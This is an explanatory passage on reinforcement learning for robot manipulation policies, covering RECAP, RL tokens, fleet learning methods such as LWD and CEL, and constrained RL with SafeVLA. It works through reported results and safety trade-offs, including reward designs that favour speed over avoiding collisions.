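A policy's average success rate can rise while the policy keeps making one particular mistake. Amin and colleagues therefore chose one mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and tested whether practice could remove it.

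One experiment used a single orange T-shirt, laid flat on the table in a position that often led the policy to fold it wrongly. A trial succeeded only if the robot folded the shirt correctly within 200 seconds, with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 trials, the policy succeeded 97% of the time and still worked fast.

People applied the collar rule only when they judged the finished shirt. Nobody programmed the rule or marked when a fold went wrong. The value function linked people's judgments to earlier movements. A trial that ends with the collar down receives the large penalty, and after enough of these trials, the value function should predict failure as soon as the arms turn the shirt the wrong way, long before the fold is finished.

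Suppose the value drops from −0.40 to −0.90 during that turn. The advantage is then −0.05 − 0.90 + 0.40 = −0.55, so the turn gets the negative label even if the arms moved smoothly. In trials where the shirt ends up the right way round, the turn gets the positive label. The training data now includes both kinds of turn from almost the same starting position, so asking the policy for a positively labelled action makes the correct turn more likely.

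This works only if the policy sometimes gets the fold right by itself. If every trial failed, the value function would predict failure from the start, and its predictions would not distinguish a good turn from a bad one. Some actions would still get the positive label, because Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that a fixed share passes, but these would only be the least bad ones. A person would then have to take over and demonstrate the correct fold.

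It isn't entirely clear whether the policy learned from human corrections here. Amin and colleagues write that it learned without any interventions or additional demonstrations, but an appendix to their November 2025 version lists about 1,000 trials without interventions and 658 with corrections for this experiment. They may have collected the corrections without using them for the 97% result. If they did use them, the experiment is still good evidence that RECAP can remove a specific mistake, but weaker evidence that practice alone is enough.

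The same approach could stop a robot from sweeping the kettle aside. The people judging the trials would count a delivery as a success only if the kettle hadn't moved. The robot could practise with a cold, empty kettle. As long as the policy sometimes went round the kettle, the value function could learn to predict failure when the arm headed straight for it.

Results would probably be worse in a real kitchen. The shirt experiment used one shirt in one position, while kettles and mugs can stand anywhere. Failures are also more dangerous around boiling water. If a robot fetched two mugs a day with a 97% success rate, and every failure was a collision with the kettle, it would hit the kettle about once every two weeks.

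Rare mistakes are also harder to remove than common ones. The policy folded the shirt wrongly often enough to provide plenty of examples, but if it hit the kettle once in 200 trials, 1,200 trials would contain only about six collisions. *RePO-VLA* (2026), a related method for teaching recovery, addresses this with data for which researchers deliberately forced slips, moved objects out of place and recorded how to recover. The paper notes that severe failures are more common in this data than in a policy's ordinary trials.

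### Results from other groups

Other researchers have found that RECAP usually helps, but not always, and often by less. *ViVa* (2026) tested it on real robots folding shirts, packing boxes and organising paper rolls. RECAP's success rate averaged 63%, compared with 40% and 47% for two policies trained only by imitation. Replacing its value function with one built on a video-generating model raised the average to 80%. All the individual success rates were multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten trials per task, but the results support the idea that better value estimates lead to better policies.

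*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) introduces a different method for groups of robots and compares it with RECAP. One round of RECAP raised average success on five real tasks from 81% to about 86%, although the policy got slightly worse at packing phones.

*SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on seven simulated tasks, with 1,400 trials per method. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded 67.3% of the time, and RECAP raised this to 76.5%. HG-DAgger, a simpler method that imitates the corrections without a value function, reached 82.1%.

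This suggests that good corrections can be more useful than an estimate of which actions were good. But the corrections in this experiment were unusually good. Unlike a person taking over a moving arm, the planning software that produced them had access to the simulator's exact object positions and could return to an earlier moment in a failed trial.

Wang and colleagues blame part of RECAP's lower score on the value function, which can memorise its training trials when there are few and then give unreliable labels. They changed the method so that the value function never labels a trial it was trained on, and they smoothed out rapid fluctuations in its predictions. The changes raised the simulated success rate to 79.4%. They also raised a real robot's success at plugging in an Ethernet cable from 18 to 24 of 25 trials.

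The most negative result comes from *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which trained a simulated arm to move a chess king from one named square to another. The paper tried several versions of RECAP's labels, and none did measurably better than imitation learning. The policy responded to the labels, since it succeeded in 30% of trials when asked for a positive action and 24% when asked for a negative one. But the policy that produced the practice trials, which was trained only on demonstrations, had succeeded in 32%.

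Strengthening the preference didn't help much either. Success was 31% with *β* = 1.5 and fell to 23% with *β* = 2.5. Kripner and Straka also tried software that took over just before a failure and corrected it, but they found no consistent gain.

The experiment left out two parts of the original method, the pretraining with advantage labels and the human corrections, and it tested only one task. Even so, the result shows that adding outcome labels to a policy's own trials doesn't guarantee an improvement. The chess task may also be a poor fit for the method, because a grasp that is a few millimetres off topples the king. Training on the labels can make the policy favour its better grasps, but it can't make them more precise if few were precise to begin with.

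### What the reward leaves out

RECAP still needs a lot of human work. Somebody has to judge every trial, put the shirt or the cup back, and be ready to take over. Two rounds of 600 trials require 1,200 judgements and about as many resets.

The judgements also determine which kinds of harm the policy is trained to avoid. In the espresso task, a trial failed if the robot spilled coffee or dropped the portafilter, so the policy was trained to avoid both. In the laundry task, the judges looked at how well the robot folded the item and where it put it, so knocking a glass off the table on the way wouldn't necessarily have affected the result.

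If the judges ignore the kettle in the same way, pushing it aside delays the robot by a second or two at most, and if that clears the way to the mug, the push can even have a positive advantage. When the judges count a harm as a failure, it gets the same penalty as any other failure, so spilling boiling water on somebody would be penalized no more than running out of time.

The reward also favours speed. Suppose the robot has a choice between a wide route round the kettle, with 350 steps left, and a shortcut close to it, with 300 steps left. Assume that the wide route always succeeds and that a failure has the lowest possible value, −1. If the shortcut fails with probability *p*, the two routes are worth:

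wide route: −0.35

shortcut: −0.30 × (1 − *p*) − 1 × *p* = −0.30 − 0.70*p*

The shortcut has the higher value as long as *p* is below 0.05/0.70, or about 7%. Saving one second would therefore justify hitting the kettle in up to one trial in 14, even though every collision counted as a failure. A larger penalty relative to the value of saving time would lower this figure, but training would still trade safety for speed unless the researchers tracked harm separately, for example with a safety cost.

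A policy that drops fewer cups is safer in that respect, and RECAP's espresso results probably include some of that benefit. But Amin and colleagues didn't count collisions, excessive force or near misses, so we can't tell from their results whether the faster policies took more risks.

### Practising only the hardest few seconds

RECAP retrains the whole policy between rounds, which is a slow way to fix a problem that affects only a few seconds of a task. For example, a robot may pick up a screwdriver easily but fail to line up its tip with a tiny screw. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, leaves the large policy unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the robot's movements during the difficult part.

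The small network can't process all of the VLA's internal features, so the researchers first train an encoder to compress them into one short list of numbers, the RL token. They train it together with a decoder that tries to reconstruct the original features from the token, which forces the encoder to preserve as much of the useful information as possible.

Two small networks then learn from practice. The critic is a kind of value function that estimates how well a trial will turn out if the robot carries out a given action chunk. The actor receives the RL token, the state of the arm and the chunk that the VLA proposes, and outputs an edited chunk. Its training minimises:

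loss = −*Q*(*x*, *a*) + *λ* × ‖*a* − *ã*‖²

*Q* is the critic's estimate for chunk *a* in situation *x*, *ã* is the VLA's proposal, and *λ* sets how closely the actor must follow that proposal. The actor therefore departs from the proposal only when the critic predicts a large enough improvement. To keep the actor from simply copying the proposal, Xu and colleagues hide it in half of the training examples.

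A person decides when the small network takes over from the VLA, marks each attempt as a success or failure, and can intervene. After training, the VLA can learn to hand over control itself.

| | RECAP | RL tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What practice changes | The whole policy | A small network that edits the policy's movements |
| When it learns | Between rounds of hundreds of trials | Continuously, while the robot practises |
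| Amount of practice | 300 to 960 trials per round | 400 to 1,000 trials |
| Suited to | Long tasks such as making espresso | Precise phases lasting 5 to 20 seconds |

Xu and colleagues tested the method on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. On the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already fairly reliable with the cable and the charger, and the main gain there was speed. The robot completed the difficult phase of those tasks about three times as fast.

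This training took between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data per task, not counting resets. The Ethernet task needed 15 minutes of data, collected over two hours, according to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026). After training, the median insertion took 66 steps, or 1.3 seconds, compared with 146 steps for a person controlling the robot and 228 for the original policy.

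When Xu and colleagues removed the loss term that keeps the actor close to the VLA's proposal, performance on the Ethernet task fell more than with any other change they tried. When they hid the proposal from the actor, it eventually learned the task just as well but failed much more often during training. On a physical robot, each of those failures can damage something. Starting from the VLA's proposal is safe only if the VLA is already reasonably safe.

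Practice also produced a movement that the robot could not have learned by imitation, because nobody had demonstrated it. The original policy would approach the Ethernet port, back off and try again, sometimes repeatedly. The new policy pushes the connector straight in and, if it catches, keeps pressing and wiggles it until it goes in. This is a good way to plug in a cable, but the person supervising marks only success or failure, so an insertion that strains the port gets the same reward as a gentle one.

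## What happens when many robots learn from their trials together?

A single robot seldom practises enough to encounter its rare mistakes. Suppose a policy knocks the kettle over once in every 1,000 trials. The chance that 600 trials, a typical round of RECAP practice, include no such accident is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. A 95% chance of recording at least one takes about 3,000 trials, and training usually needs several examples of a mistake to correct it.

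One robot running nonstop would need four weeks to complete 10,000 trials, at about four minutes per trial including the reset. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots completed 9,834 trials in about seven hours. In that many trials, an accident with a one-in-1,000 chance per trial would happen about ten times on average.

This arithmetic holds only if the accident is equally likely in every trial. If it happens only when the kettle's handle points towards the mug, 96 robots at identical tables may never record it, so adding robots helps most when their surroundings differ.

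A fleet also learns faster. *SOP* (2026) describes a system for training one policy on several robots at once. After three hours, the policy's success rate was 80.5% with one robot and 92.5% with four. The time needed to reach 80% fell roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

### One policy for 16 robots

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a single policy on 16 two-armed robots. Four of the policy's eight tasks involved restocking a grocery store. The other four, which took three to five minutes each, were making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes.

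The method, LWD, starts with 652.5 hours of recordings. About half are demonstrations, and the rest are trials by earlier policies and sessions in which people deliberately explored failures and unusual situations. After training on these recordings, the robots practised for four hours, which produced about 60 hours of new data. People could take over when a robot needed correcting. A trial earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise.

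LWD uses a critic to score individual action chunks and a value model to predict the distribution of those scores over the actions recorded in similar situations. RECAP's value function also predicts a distribution, but RECAP takes its average, while LWD takes a quantile, the score that a chosen share of the actions do not exceed.

Suppose the mug is behind the kettle, and 70% of the recorded reaches score 0.3 while the other 30% score 0.9. The average is 0.48, which matches neither group. The 60% quantile is 0.3 and the 80% quantile is 0.9. If the policy can learn to make the better kind of reach, 0.9 is the more useful estimate of the situation's value.

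LWD chooses the quantile level *τ* for each situation:

*τ* = base level − 0.3 × *H*

*H* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how spread out the prediction is, so the estimate becomes more cautious when the value model is unsure. The base level is 0.6 for the initial recordings and 0.9 during practice. In the example, *H* is about 0.12, so the level is 0.57 for the initial recordings, which gives a value of 0.3, and 0.87 during practice, which gives a value of 0.9.

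This optimism has a drawback for safety. If one in ten of the recorded reaches had tipped the kettle over and scored 0, the situation would still be worth 0.9 during practice. The critic would score those reaches low, so training would steer the policy away from them, but it wouldn't teach the robot to avoid positions where a bad reach is so dangerous.

### Using the critic to improve a movement

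The critic can also show how to improve a chunk. The critic's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each number in the chunk would raise the score, for example by moving the wrist slightly further from the kettle. RECAP's labels don't give this direction, because they only mark recorded movements as good or bad.

This gradient is hard to use with a flow-matching policy because the policy builds each chunk from noise in several steps. Wang and colleagues describe passing the gradient back through every step as computationally demanding and numerically unstable, so they use Q-learning with adjoint matching instead. A frozen copy of the policy from before RL generates a chunk, and the software calculates the critic's gradient for the finished chunk. The software then works backwards along the frozen copy's path to derive a correction for each generation step. The new policy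 learns these corrections one step at a time.

The training aims for this distribution of actions:

new probability ∝ frozen copy's probability × exp(*Q*/*λ*)

*Q* is the critic's score, and a larger *λ* keeps the new policy closer to the frozen copy. If the frozen copy grasps the mug by the handle 60% of the time and by the rim 40%, and the critic scores these grasps 0.9 and 0.3, the new policy uses the handle 67% of the time with *λ* = 2, the setting in these experiments. With *λ* = 0.2, it would use the handle 97% of the time. Staying close to the frozen copy matters because the critic can be wrong about movements that no robot has tried.

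### How well the shared policy worked

| Method | Restocking tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| LWD before fleet practice | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| LWD after fleet practice | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The restocking figures are success rates, but the figures for long tasks are average scores per step. A step earned full marks for a clean success and half marks for a minor flaw or a single retry. A robot that missed one step of a six-step task in every second trial would score 92% while completing only half of the trials. The 95% average is therefore not the share of tasks the robots completed.

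LWD also had more data than the other methods. Wang and colleagues trained RECAP on the demonstrations and about 120 hours of its own trials, but not on the sessions in which people explored failures. A better test of the value model is their comparison of LWD with a version that predicted a single number instead of a spread. That version used the same data sources and reached 88% after practice, and most of the gap between it and LWD was on the long tasks.

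These gains are in task performance. Wang and colleagues write that their method doesn't explicitly model safety, and the robot might have lost only half a mark in the tests for a small spill of hot tea.

LWD's reward favors speed less than RECAP's did in the shortcut example. One second of delay reduces the value of a success by about 0.3%. Saving a second by passing close to the kettle would therefore be worthwhile only if it caused a failure in fewer than about one trial in 330, compared with one in 14 under RECAP's reward.

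### Learning from successes that resemble a failure

Researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI took a simpler approach in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which they call Collective Experience Learning (CEL). They trained a separate π0 policy for each of five tasks, first on demonstrations and human corrections. After that, the robots supplied all the movements that the policies learned from:

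1. Robots attempt the task, and a person labels each trial as a success or a failure.
2. The software stores the successful trials.
3. For each failed trial, it takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends just before the trial did.
4. It searches the successful trials for the ten segments most like the clip, comparing camera images and joint positions.
5. It extends each segment by a second at both ends, and training imitates the movements in these segments more often.

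For example, if one robot's gripper keeps missing the mug's handle, the software finds moments when other robots reached for a handle in a similar position and succeeded. It can find these matches even if the successful robot took up to twice as long to make the same movement as the robot that failed.

Every action chunk in the stored successes has a weight *w*, which determines how often training uses it. After each search, the software updates all the weights:

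new *w* = 0.88 × old *w* + overlap

The overlap is the fraction of the chunk that lies inside a matching segment, summed over all matches. A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. If it lies completely inside one match, its weight rises to 1.44, and if it matches nothing, its weight falls to 0.44. Training then uses the matched chunk about three times as often as the unmatched one. The factor of 0.88 makes failures count for less as they age.

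The improvement depended on the search. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the full method raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. Without the search, imitating all successes equally lowered it to 64.2%.

One reason may be that successful trials contain mistakes too. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a trial can include detours and repeated attempts before it succeeds, and that copying all of it can teach a policy avoidable failures. They built a model that cuts out the idle and harmful parts and keeps progress and recoveries. Adding the trimmed trials to human recovery data made the gains in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large as those from training on the recovery data alone.

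### Is imitating successes as good as RL?

CEL uses supervised learning, because the policy copies recorded actions and has no critic or value function. But the outcomes of the robot's own trials determine which actions it copies, so CEL is closer to RL than this description suggests. The researchers prove that if all the successes come from the current policy, a small imitation step moves the policy in the same direction as a step that directly increases its success rate.

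In the earlier mug example, RECAP's positive labels raised the share of handle grasps from 60% to 84%. Copying only the successful trials would have the same effect if each kind of grasp succeeded as often as it received a positive label.

RECAP can mark one bad second in a successful trial and keep the good movements from a failed one. By contrast, CEL never copies a failed trial, even if only the last second went wrong, but it can copy any part of a successful one. If the arm pushes the kettle aside and still delivers the mug, CEL may copy the push unless the person labelling the trial marks the whole trial as a failure.

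The researchers did count some side effects as failures when they tested the finished policies. A flower-arranging trial failed if the robot moved the vase by more than two centimetres, and a stool-assembly trial failed if it poked the table. Labelling practice trials by the same rules would keep those mistakes out of the examples.

They ran 120 trials per task on two robots that hadn't supplied any training data:

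| Task | Before | RECAP | CEL | Robots used for CEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 16 |
| Folding T-shirts | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 16 |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 16 |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 32 |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 96 |

CEL did better on every task, but the table doesn't show that imitation is better than RL. For phone packing, RECAP had 1,436 trials and one round of training, while the 96 robots in the CEL run completed 9,834 trials. RECAP also had human corrections, which CEL didn't use at this stage.

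The CEL run with 16 robots is a closer match, since at the same pace per robot it would have produced about 1,600 trials. It reached 86.7%, compared with RECAP's 75.0%, which suggests that CEL's lead wasn't only due to data. However, most of RECAP's trials came from the earlier training with human corrections, so the two datasets still aren't equal.

LWD shows that RL can also work on a fleet, although with different robots and tasks. CEL is easier to run because it doesn't depend on a value function that may be wrong. But a value function can still lead a policy to a movement that no robot has made, which imitation can't do directly.

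### What did more robots add?

For phone packing, the researchers trained CEL with six sizes of fleet:

| Robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

The policy started at 79.2%, so practice with four or eight robots made it worse. The researchers suggest that small fleets recorded too few kinds of success to match the failures. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also ran more trials. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of different robots from the benefit of more data.

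Training on a single robot can be even worse. In an earlier stage, the researchers used human corrections from one robot to improve stool assembly. Success on the two test robots fell from 63% to under 2%, even though all the robots were the same model. Corrections from four robots raised success to 80%.

The final phone-packing policy failed twice in 120 trials. This is good evidence that common failures became much rarer, but 120 trials would miss a one-in-1,000 accident about 89% of the time. The researchers also didn't report how often any particular rare fault occurred before and after training.

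### The people behind the fleet

CEL doesn't need people to demonstrate corrections during practice, but it still needs a lot of their time. In the 96-robot run, the fleet finished about 24 trials a minute outside the lunch break. Operators had to label them, reset the scenes and watch for danger.

Zhai and colleagues had two people supervise twelve robots. One person stayed at a remote-control station and took over when necessary, while the other walked among the robots, reset the scenes and decided which robot needed help. The policies reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks. *Fleet-DAgger*, a system covered in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), automates the choice of which robot to help, using past failures, uncertainty and predicted risk.

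### Practising what the robot does badly

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, tried to remove most of the labelling and resetting. Their system, FIND, used one robot arm rather than a fleet. A vision-language model used an image of the table to identify which of eight listed tasks were possible, then chose one. It compared pictures from before and after the attempt to judge whether the robot had succeeded.

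The tasks came in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so the end of one could be the start of another. FIND favoured tasks that the robot failed more often. It weighted each possible task by 1 minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum weight. If three tasks were possible and the robot had succeeded at them 90%, 60% and 50% of the time, FIND would choose them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%.

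A small network learned corrections to the movements of a frozen π0.5 policy. The robot used a correction only if a critic predicted that it would improve the outcome by more than a set amount. Average success rose from 55% to 71.9%, according to human judges. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed a person to rearrange the scene 30 times, usually because it had dropped something in an awkward position.

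In Fang and colleagues' test, the vision-language model judged all 100 outcomes correctly. It could save a fleet's operators from labeling thousands of outcomes themselves. But two pictures can't show everything that happened between them, such as an arm brushing against a hot kettle without moving it.

FIND also selects tasks by how often the robot fails them, so it can miss rare faults. An accident that happens once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 2% chance of appearing in the last 20. If the robot usually delivers the mug, FIND will give that task very little practice, even if the remaining failures are the most dangerous ones.

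### Do the gains carry over?

CEL's tests show that the improvement carries over to other robots of the same model, but they don't show that it extends to new objects or tasks. Each policy learned one task at one site, and the T-shirt tests used the same three colours as the training.

LWD's evidence is somewhat broader, because one policy handled all eight tasks. The restocking tests varied the products, shelf layouts, clutter and instructions. But the robots had practised every task, so the results don't show whether practice at making tea would help them make coffee. During fleet practice, Wang and colleagues updated only the part of the policy that generates movements and left its vision-language model unchanged. This may protect the policy's knowledge of other objects, though it could still get worse at moving them.

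Pooling data can help robots in unfamiliar places. *OpenBot-Fleet* combined images from 72 wheeled robots in different homes, and the shared model became better at recognising floors in environments it hadn't seen, according to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*. Recognising a floor is much easier than moving a mug past a kettle. To test the newer methods directly, researchers could leave one task and several objects out of the fleet's practice, then measure success and collisions on them before and after that practice.

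### What if a shared update is faulty?

Robots that share a policy also share its mistakes. LWD sends a new version of the policy to every robot after every 50 training steps. In a run with 16 robots, the median delivery time was 38 seconds, and each robot loaded the new version after finishing its current trial. The published procedure doesn't include a test of the new version before its release.

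Updates can make a policy worse, as the small CEL fleets showed. Suppose a faulty version spills hot water in 5% of trials. One robot with a four-minute cycle would spill about every 80 minutes. A fleet that finishes 24 trials a minute would spill more than once a minute, probably at several tables at once.

The communication system can introduce other unsafe actions. In the CEL system, cloud servers compute the movements, and a command may arrive after the robot's software has crashed and restarted. The arm would then move according to a scene that no longer exists. To prevent this, the system attaches an identity to every command, and the restarted software rejects any command meant for the software that crashed. Crashes and other faults are common in a large fleet. The 96-robot run had 30 in one day.

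Each reply from the servers also includes the policy version that produced it, which would help engineers trace a spill to a particular update. Tracing would be harder in a system that keeps recordings on each robot and shares only changes to the model. That arrangement could make sense in homes, where people may not want to upload video of their kitchens.

An operator could try each new version on a few robots first. If a fault affects 5% of trials, 59 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and four robots could run them in about an hour. To have the same chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 kettle accident, the same robots would need about 50 hours. At LWD's pace, training would have replaced the policy many times in that time.

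## Can reinforcement learning make a policy safer as well as more successful?

RL makes a policy better at whatever the reward measures, and the rewards in RECAP and LWD measured success and, to varying degrees, speed. If hitting the kettle counts as a failure, training will make collisions rarer, but a few will remain where avoiding them would slow deliveries. To control harm directly, some researchers measure it separately as a safety cost, and train the policy to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average cost under a limit.

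### Putting a price on violations

The constrained problem takes one line to write down:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[safety cost] ≤ *b*

E means the average over many trials, and *b* is the limit. The most common way to solve it, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a price. Each violation lowers the policy's score by *λ*, the Lagrange multiplier:

score = reward − *λ* × safety cost

A fixed price would be simpler, but somebody would have to guess it. If it is too low, the robot pushes the kettle aside and accepts the penalty. If it is too high, the robot may learn to leave the mug where it is. The Lagrangian method instead adjusts the price after each batch of trials:

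new *λ* = old *λ* + step size × (measured cost − *b*)

Suppose the limit is 2.32 violations per trial, the latest batch averaged 12, and the step size is 0.05. The multiplier then rises by 0.05 × (12 − 2.32), or about 0.48. If a later batch averages 1.5, the multiplier falls by about 0.04, though it can't go below zero.

The price affects individual movements through their advantages. Each action now has two, one for reward and one for cost, and training combines them:

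*A* = (*A*(reward) − *λ* × *A*(cost)) / (1 + *λ*)

Dividing by 1 + *λ* keeps the updates from growing as *λ* rises. Suppose pushing the kettle aside has a reward advantage of 0.2, because it clears the way to the mug, and a cost advantage of 0.5, because it leads to more violations than usual. With *λ* = 0.1, the combined advantage is about +0.14, so training makes the push more likely. After the update above, *λ* is 0.58 and the combined advantage is about −0.06, so training makes the push less likely.

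### What SafeVLA counts as a violation

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a simulated household robot. It started with SPOC, a policy trained by imitation in simulated houses. Unlike π0, which builds movements from noise, SPOC picks one of 20 fixed actions at a time, such as rolling forward 20 centimetres or extending the arm. PPO can therefore read the probability of each action directly from the policy. Simulation also lets PPO collect as many new trials as it needs.

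The robot practised in Safety-CHORES, a set of tasks that Zhang and colleagues built from 150,000 computer-generated houses and a library of 800,000 3D objects. It had to find an object, pick one up, or do both, within 600 steps. The simulator checked for five kinds of hazard:

| Hazard | When the simulator records a violation |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a spot where little of the surrounding floor is reachable |
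| Blind spot | The robot hits something that it saw recently but can't see now |
| Fragile collection | The robot touches and disturbs an object in a dense group of movable objects |
| Critical point | The robot disturbs an object so unstable that a tiny push would move it, like a knife on the edge of a table |
| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches and disturbs something on a list of hazardous items, such as a gas canister or a handsaw |

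Each violation adds 1 to the cost. A robot that keeps driving into the same corner adds 1 at every step, so a high cost can come from getting stuck once as well as from many separate accidents.

A kettle of boiling water would count as dangerous equipment only if someone had put it on the list. Otherwise, pushing it aside would count as unsafe only if the kettle stood among other objects or near the edge of the counter.

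### Lower cost without lower success

Zhang and colleagues compared SafeVLA with *FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024), a policy trained only for success. Hu, Hendrix and colleagues had also started from SPOC and improved it with PPO in simulation. They gave a binary reward for completing the instruction and deducted nothing for collisions. Zhang and colleagues set SafeVLA's cost limit at 20% of the cost FLaRe converged to. For finding objects, that cost was about 11.6, so the limit was 2.32.

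The table shows success rates and average safety costs in houses that weren't in the training data.

| Policy | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation) | 43.0%, cost 13.504 | 86.0%, cost 10.288 | 14.0%, cost 13.970 |
| FLaRe (RL for success) | 82.2%, cost 12.356 | 91.2%, cost 7.076 | 60.5%, cost 43.364 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.755 | 91.8%, cost 7.496 | 45.0%, cost 18.190 |
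| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.854 | 92.8%, cost 0.372 | 63.7%, cost 8.084 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than FLaRe's. Its success rate was about three percentage points higher on average, but with roughly 200 trials per task, a gap that small could be due to chance. The more cautious conclusion is that the limit didn't reduce success.

Safety constraints can improve task success, even though they only rule options out, because some mistakes are both unsafe and unproductive. A robot wedged in a corner, for example, is violating a safety rule and failing its task. FLaRe's failed trials tended to have higher safety costs than its successful ones, which suggests that many of the same mistakes caused both problems.

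The table also shows that training with RL for success alone doesn't have a consistent effect on safety. Compared with SPOC, FLaRe had slightly fewer violations when finding objects and about 30% fewer when picking them up. On the combined task, FLaRe had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 14% for SPOC, but three times as many violations.

The project page for *SafeVLA* describes one such success, in which a robot without safety training had to find a bowl and pick it up. On the way, it pushed a cooler across the floor, caught on a bathtub and scattered a set of billiard balls. When it reached the bowl, it banged its arm repeatedly against a drawer before completing the task.

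### What happens when the robot can't succeed

Zhang and colleagues also built scenes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, in which all the policies failed almost every time. The average costs were very different:

| Policy | Safety cost per trial |
|---|---|
| FLaRe | 71.68 |
| SPOC | 14.63 |
| SafeVLA | 2.20 |

FLaRe's safety cost was almost five times that of the imitation policy it started from. Reinforcement learning had made the robot much better at its tasks, but also much more dangerous when it couldn't do them.

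The reward probably explains this. A robot that pushes against an obstacle sometimes gets past it and finishes the task, and FLaRe's training rewarded the whole trial without penalizing collisions. When the task is impossible, pushing can't help, but the robot has learned to keep doing it. If the trials ran for all 600 steps, a cost of 71.68 is about one violation every eight steps. SPOC learned by copying demonstrations, which gave it no such incentive.

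SafeVLA usually explored cautiously for a while, then largely stopped moving if it found no way to proceed. This is a good way to fail, because a robot looking for a mug that is in the dishwasher should eventually give up without breaking anything.

Rewording the instructions produced a similar pattern. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, FLaRe's success at finding objects fell from 82% to 57% and its cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5. SPOC's success and cost both fell. SafeVLA succeeded in 75% of trials at a cost of 2.5. With garbled instructions, SafeVLA succeeded in only 30% of trials, but its cost was still about 2.5.

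This matters for any robot trained with a reward for success, because every household will sometimes give it tasks it can't do. Tests that use only feasible tasks would not have shown most of the effect. The evidence comes from one simulator and one policy of each kind, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether it succeeds at the task. Their statistics don't quite support that. Safety cost and success were still negatively correlated, at −0.18 (*p* = 0.014), compared with −0.39 for FLaRe. They treat the SafeVLA result as no correlation because they chose a significance threshold of 0.01.

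### Which parts of the method mattered?

A policy can learn to avoid a hazard only if it encounters that hazard in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, its safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.85 to 5.01, slightly worse than FLaRe with a fixed penalty, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Some of that drop in success may have come from training in one room instead of whole houses, since the experiment changed the scenes and removed the hazards at the same time.

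This requirement is a problem for physical robots. A robot would have to knock over some boiling kettles to learn about them the way SafeVLA learned about corners. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that unsafe exploration by a robot, unlike a language model's, has physical consequences. In simulation, SafeVLA's average cost usually fell below the limit within about a million of its 15 million training steps, but it had many collisions before that.

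The adjustable penalty also helped. Zhang and colleagues trained several versions with fixed penalties, and none that kept its cost under the limit succeeded as often as the Lagrangian version. The fixed penalty in the main table shows how hard it is to guess a good value. It cut cost by more than half on the object-finding task but did not reduce it on the pickup task, and it lowered success on the combined task by 15 percentage points.

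The Lagrangian method still requires someone to choose the cost limit. A stricter limit, set at 10% of FLaRe's cost, reduced violations further and may have slightly lowered success.

### What an average can hide

A limit on the average number of violations is a weak guarantee because a single trial can still have many. If 99 trials out of 100 have no violations and the last has 200, the average is 2, which is under SafeVLA's limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee zero violations during training and shouldn't be confused with a hard safety filter, which blocks bad actions as the robot runs.

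Training may even raise a policy's violation rate towards the permitted limit. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a simulated agent crossed a grid in which a fifth of the tiles were lava. As the multipliers adapted, its violation rate rose towards the permitted level. This follows from the formula, since the agent could have earned more reward by using any unused allowance.

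Some evidence suggests that SafeVLA reduced severe cases as well as the average cost. Zhang and colleagues report that none of its trials had a cost above 10, and that its worst trial had about a thirty-fifth of the cost of FLaRe's worst. These figures are presumably for the object-finding task, because the average cost on the combined task was already 8.

SafeVLA's cost of 8 also doesn't show that it is safe enough for a home. If Zhang and colleagues applied the same 20% rule to the combined task, the limit was about 8.7, or 20% of FLaRe's cost of 43.4, and SafeVLA met it. But because that limit depends on how dangerous FLaRe was, it could still be far too high.

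The cost also counts every violation as 1, regardless of severity, so bumping a door frame counts as much as knocking a knife off a table. A robot that scalded somebody once in every trial and did nothing else wrong would be well under a limit of 2.32. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for simplicity and suggest weighting violations by severity in future work.

Adding different hazards together causes a related problem, which shows up when the cost of finding objects is split by type:

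| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
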